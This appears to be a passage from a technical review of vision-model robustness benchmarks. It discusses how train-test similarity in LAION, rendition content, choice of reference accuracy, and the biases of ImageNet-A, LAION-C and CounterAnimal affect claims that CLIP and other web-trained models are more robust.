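The simplest kind of overlap is a copy of a test image in the training set. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for copies in LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million image-text pairs. LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. The pattern reverses for the ordinary ImageNet test images, of which 2.67% have near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set and 0.14% in LAION-400M.

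CLIP is also more accurate on test images that resemble training images without being copies of them. The team measured the similarity of two images as the cosine between their vectors in a CLIP model. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when the closest LAION image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when LAION contained a copy. This could be because common subjects are easy to classify and also have many lookalikes, so the team removed the lookalikes and retrained CLIP.

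They removed a LAION image *x* if, for any test image *t*,

$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z)$$

where *s* is the similarity and *z* runs over ImageNet's training images. If the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a lion has a similarity of 0.6, every LAION image closer to the sketch than that goes. The test set is then as far from the remaining LAION images as it is from ImageNet. The team began with a deduplicated LAION of 200 million pairs and added ImageNet's training images, captioned with their class names.

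| Lookalikes removed for | Removed (millions) | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 68.7 | 59.7 | 72.9 | 50.2 | 44.0 | 23.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 59.5 | 69.4 | 44.8 | 44.1 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 59.6 | 69.5 | 46.9 | 45.1 | 23.4 |
| all six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 58.6 | 67.9 | 44.1 | 44.4 | 22.2 |

Removing lookalikes from the training data lowers CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that an ordinary classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so CLIP's advantage shrinks from about 36 points to 31. They found only about 270,000 lookalikes each for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, and removing them barely changed accuracy, so lookalikes don't explain CLIP's robustness on ordinary photographs.

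They also tried the opposite and kept only the 100 million LAION images most similar to the six test sets. CLIP trained on these roughly matched the model trained on all 200 million, so choosing images that resemble the benchmarks can evidently make up for having half as much data. DINOv2's strength on ImageNet-style tests may likewise come partly from its ImageNet-like training set.

### Training on photographs alone

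A network trained without lookalikes of a lion sketch can still learn what sketches look like from the sketches of other animals in its training set. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the whole style from the training set.

They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. They trained classifiers on these labels and set the thresholds so that about 98% of the images assigned to a category belonged there. At least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION, about 16 million images, were renditions, and a looser threshold gives 13.9%. The same two thresholds give 0.4% and 1.2% for ImageNet's training set. At least 6.4% of the collection from the lookalike experiment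 were renditions, which could explain why so much of CLIP's advantage on sketches remained.

The team then trained CLIP models on equal numbers of images, varying the mix of photographs and renditions. The accuracies below are averages over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions. Some of these test sets contain pictures of the wrong kind (at least 5% of ImageNet-R, for example), so the team also tested on cleaned versions.

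| 57 million training images | Photographs | Renditions | Photographs, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions nearly doubles accuracy on renditions and barely changes it on photographs. The gap between photograph-only and random LAION training is about the same at every training-set size from 4 million to 57 million images.

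On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A together, the photograph-only models have the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION, but on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch they have much less. Data diversity can still explain both results, but the kind of diversity needed depends on the test set. Varied photographs are enough for test sets of photographs, while most of the benefit on renditions comes from training on renditions. Broad training on photographs also helps a little with renditions, since models that start with more photographs need far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

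### JFT, Instagram and LVD-142M

Both studies trained only CLIP models. No comparable audit appears to exist for a non-contrastive model. Google keeps JFT private and Facebook has not released its Instagram training photographs, so outsiders can't count the renditions in either dataset.

The JFT and hashtag networks' high scores on ImageNet-R still show that a network can learn to recognise renditions without captions, even if its training data included them. The scores can't establish that these networks would recognise objects in a style they have never seen. If JFT is as rich in renditions as LAION, ImageNet-R measures how well the JFT networks learned a kind of picture that was already in their training data.

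Somewhat more is known about LVD-142M, DINOv2's training set. Its builders removed images close to their evaluation pictures, which guards against copies. But for CLIP, removing close matches lowered accuracy by only a few points, while removing all images in the same style lowered it by about half. The images retrieved to resemble ImageNet's photographs are probably mostly photographs too. This would help explain why DINOv2 trails OpenCLIP on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch while matching or beating it on photographs, but nobody has published a count of the renditions in LVD-142M. DINOv3's 10-point gain on ImageNet-R is equally hard to interpret, because its training images came from a different source.

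Mayilvahanan and colleagues' classifiers need no captions, so someone with access to LVD-142M could use them to sort its images and train DINOv2 on the photographs alone. The closest existing experiment is Proteus, whose students were trained only on ImageNet's photographs. However, their teacher had been trained on LVD-142M, so the experiment doesn't show which training images the teacher needed.

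### A baseline with two reference test sets

The baseline predicts accuracy on a shifted test set from ImageNet accuracy, which is appropriate for a network trained on ImageNet. But for a network trained on JFT or web images, ImageNet is itself a shifted test set, so ImageNet accuracy understates the network's accuracy on images like its training data. The baseline then predicts too low an accuracy on the shifted set, which makes ρ too high.

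In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that the choice of reference accuracy can change which models look more robust. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models looked more robust when the reference was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

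Their remedy is to use both references at once. If *x* is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and *y* its accuracy on the second reference set, the predicted accuracy β satisfies

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x, y)) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b$$

and effective robustness is again the actual shifted accuracy minus β. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line.

As a made-up example, suppose the weights are 0.6 for ImageNet and 0.4 for web images, and *b* is −0.2. Two models both score 70% on ImageNet, but on web images the first scores 40% and the second 60%. The plane predicts scores under shift of about 54% for the first and 62% for the second. If both models score as predicted, the second is 8 points more robust when judged by ImageNet alone, but each has a ρ of zero when web images are also used as a reference.

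Shi and colleagues made the second test set from held-out image-text pairs whose captions matched ImageNet class names. They fitted the plane to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION pairs, or on mixtures of the two. The fit included the CLIP models they trained themselves, which helps pull those models' average ρ towards zero. The downloaded OpenCLIP models are a fairer test because they were not part of the fit. The values below are ρ in points.

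| Test set | Own CLIP models, one reference | Own CLIP models, two references | OpenCLIP, one reference | OpenCLIP, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5 | −0.7 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.7 | −1.1 | 38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | 4.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 | −1.4 |
| Mean | 6.0 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 1.3 |

OpenCLIP's average advantage falls from 22.6 points to 1.3, although it is still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R. The plane also fits far better than a line. On ImageNet-R, the plane explains 98% of the variation (r² = 0.98), compared with 22% for the line.

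Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers. This is fair if robustness means performing better than a model's accuracy on data similar to its training data would predict. But LAION contains millions of renditions, and a test set drawn from it may contain some too. Adjusting for accuracy on that set would then remove part of the advantage that data diversity is supposed to explain. Their conclusion is compatible with the data-diversity explanation, because the training images determine where a model is accurate and CLIP's method adds little beyond that.

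The finding that fitting to ImageNet destroys robustness is weaker when the baseline uses two references instead of one. Averaged over the four test sets, Shi and colleagues' LAION-trained CLIP models have a ρ of 6.0 with one reference, and fine-tuned ones have −1.3. With two references, the values are 0.0 and 2.0. The groups of models are not perfectly matched, and YFCC-trained models still lose about a point after fine-tuning. Even so, much of the apparent loss seems to arise because fine-tuning trains the models on ImageNet data, which raises the accuracy predicted by the baseline.

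In the lookalike experiment, adding ImageNet's captioned images to LAION raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 62.1% to 68.7%. Yet ρ fell only from 5.0 to 3.9 points, measured against the ImageNetV2 baseline that Andreassen and colleagues published. So training on ImageNet's images and class names doesn't necessarily remove the advantage when they make up less than 1% of the data.

One of Shi and colleagues' results leaves open the possibility that the training objective may affect robustness. SLIP, which adds SimCLR's image-matching task to CLIP training, still has an average ρ of 3.2 points with two references, compared with −1.3 for CLIP models that the same developers also trained on YFCC. The researchers draw no firm conclusion, because SimCLR's altered images also change the training data.

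The method requires knowing the training distribution, so it can't be applied to JFT, the Instagram sets or OpenAI's CLIP data. Shi and colleagues leave self-supervised and hashtag-trained networks to future work. The finding that JFT classifiers match zero-shot CLIP on ImageNetV2 still holds as a comparison, since neither was fitted to ImageNet. However, the 5 or 6 points that both score there may be largely due to the reference used.

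### ImageNet-A and the ResNet-50 filter

ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. This selection caused the bend in Taori and colleagues' plot, and it also favours networks that make different mistakes from a ResNet-50.

Suppose a ResNet-50 and a second network each misclassify a quarter of a large pool of pictures, and the filter keeps only the pictures the ResNet-50 gets wrong. The second network scores 0% on those pictures if it makes the same mistakes as the ResNet-50, and 75% if its mistakes are unrelated. A change of architecture or training method could therefore raise a network's ImageNet-A score without making it more robust in general. Shi and colleagues left ImageNet-A out because of this filtering.

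Some earlier results depend on including ImageNet-A. With linear probes, the largest DINOv2 model and OpenCLIP ViT-G were level on average over four shifted sets, but without ImageNet-A, DINOv2 averages 73.2% and OpenCLIP 77.1%. DINOv3 remains close to the best image-text models, averaging 80.7% on the four sets other than ImageNet-A, against 81.1% for SigLIP 2 and 81.5% for PEcore. The older JFT network, ViT-H/14, compares better with CLIP when ImageNet-A is excluded, because its shortfall came mainly from that set.

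### LAION-C

Newer benchmarks are meant to test web-trained models on kinds of images that were not in their training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that blur, noise and compression artefacts are common in web collections, so older tests built on them are no longer unfamiliar to these models. They designed six more unusual distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with small image patches, and a third redraws it as bent vertical lines. Each distortion has five levels of intensity, and models classify the images into 16 broad categories.

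LAION-C's images are artificially edited, so it does not measure a natural distribution shift. Every classifier in the ranking was also trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Network | Pretraining | ImageNet | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | masked images | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02-L | masked images | 90.1 | 66.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's image-text pairs | 88.3 | 57.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION image-text pairs | 88.6 | 57.3 |
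| BEiT-v2-L | masked images | 87.4 | 47.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | labels, full ImageNet | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION image-text pairs | 85.4 | 36.4 |
| ResNet-50 | labels, standard ImageNet | 81.2 | 19.9 |

The average human participant scored 47.0% and the best 55.2%.

The top two networks learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest that this prepares them for partly covered objects. EVA-G scores 81.0% when geometric shapes cover the picture, against 64.4% for the better of the two large CLIP-trained transformers, but EVA-G also used larger images. EVA and BEiT-v2 are also not clean examples of training without text, because their masked-image training uses targets derived from a CLIP network.

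The two ViT-B networks allow a cleaner comparison because they are equally accurate on ImageNet. On unfamiliar distortions, the one trained on labels leads the one pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs by 10.7 points. Its smaller image patches may explain some of the lead, but image-text pretraining did not guarantee an advantage. The ranking includes no DINOv2, DINOv3 or JFT network, and a hashtag-trained network appears only in Li and colleagues' side analyses.

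High scores can also come from cues outside the object. At the highest intensity, the patches cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some networks then classify the image from what remains of the background.

The graded intensities are still useful because each of the five natural test sets offers only one degree of shift. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added increasing noise to images of handwritten digits. The ResNet-50s that did best at one noise level averaged 97% accuracy there, but only 55% two levels higher. A small difference between models on ImageNetV2 may be a poor guide to how they would compare on a stronger shift of the same kind.

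### CounterAnimal

CounterAnimal uses unedited photographs to test whether models rely on backgrounds. Wang, Lin and colleagues introduced it in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) because researchers had designed the existing test sets around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained networks. CLIP may have different weaknesses, which those sets would miss.

*SwordBench* (2026) describes the dataset as photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist, with labels that match ImageNet classes. One group of photographs shows animals in their usual surroundings, and the other shows them in unusual ones, such as a polar bear on grass. A large drop in accuracy from the first group to the second suggests that a model was using the surroundings to identify the animal.

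The accuracy of CLIP models trained on LAION or OpenAI's data drops noticeably. According to the project page for *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, networks trained on ImageNet are more robust than CLIP here, the reverse of the usual ranking. This result compares CLIP with ImageNet classifiers, so it does not show where a self-supervised or JFT network would rank.

Later work disputes that backgrounds cause the drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with a method that separates the object from its background. The gap between the groups stayed at around 10% for one strong model and 6% for another, so background cues alone cannot explain it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species.

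CounterAnimal is also biased, because its makers designed it to be hard for CLIP, much as the makers of ImageNet-A selected images that were hard for a ResNet-50. The reversed ranking therefore does not prove that ImageNet classifiers are more robust in general, but it does make CLIP's lead over them on the older test sets less impressive. The same doubt applies to the leads of JFT networks and DINOv2 over ImageNet classifiers. It applies less to comparisons of CLIP with JFT networks or DINOv2, since the older sets were not designed to be hard for any of these models.
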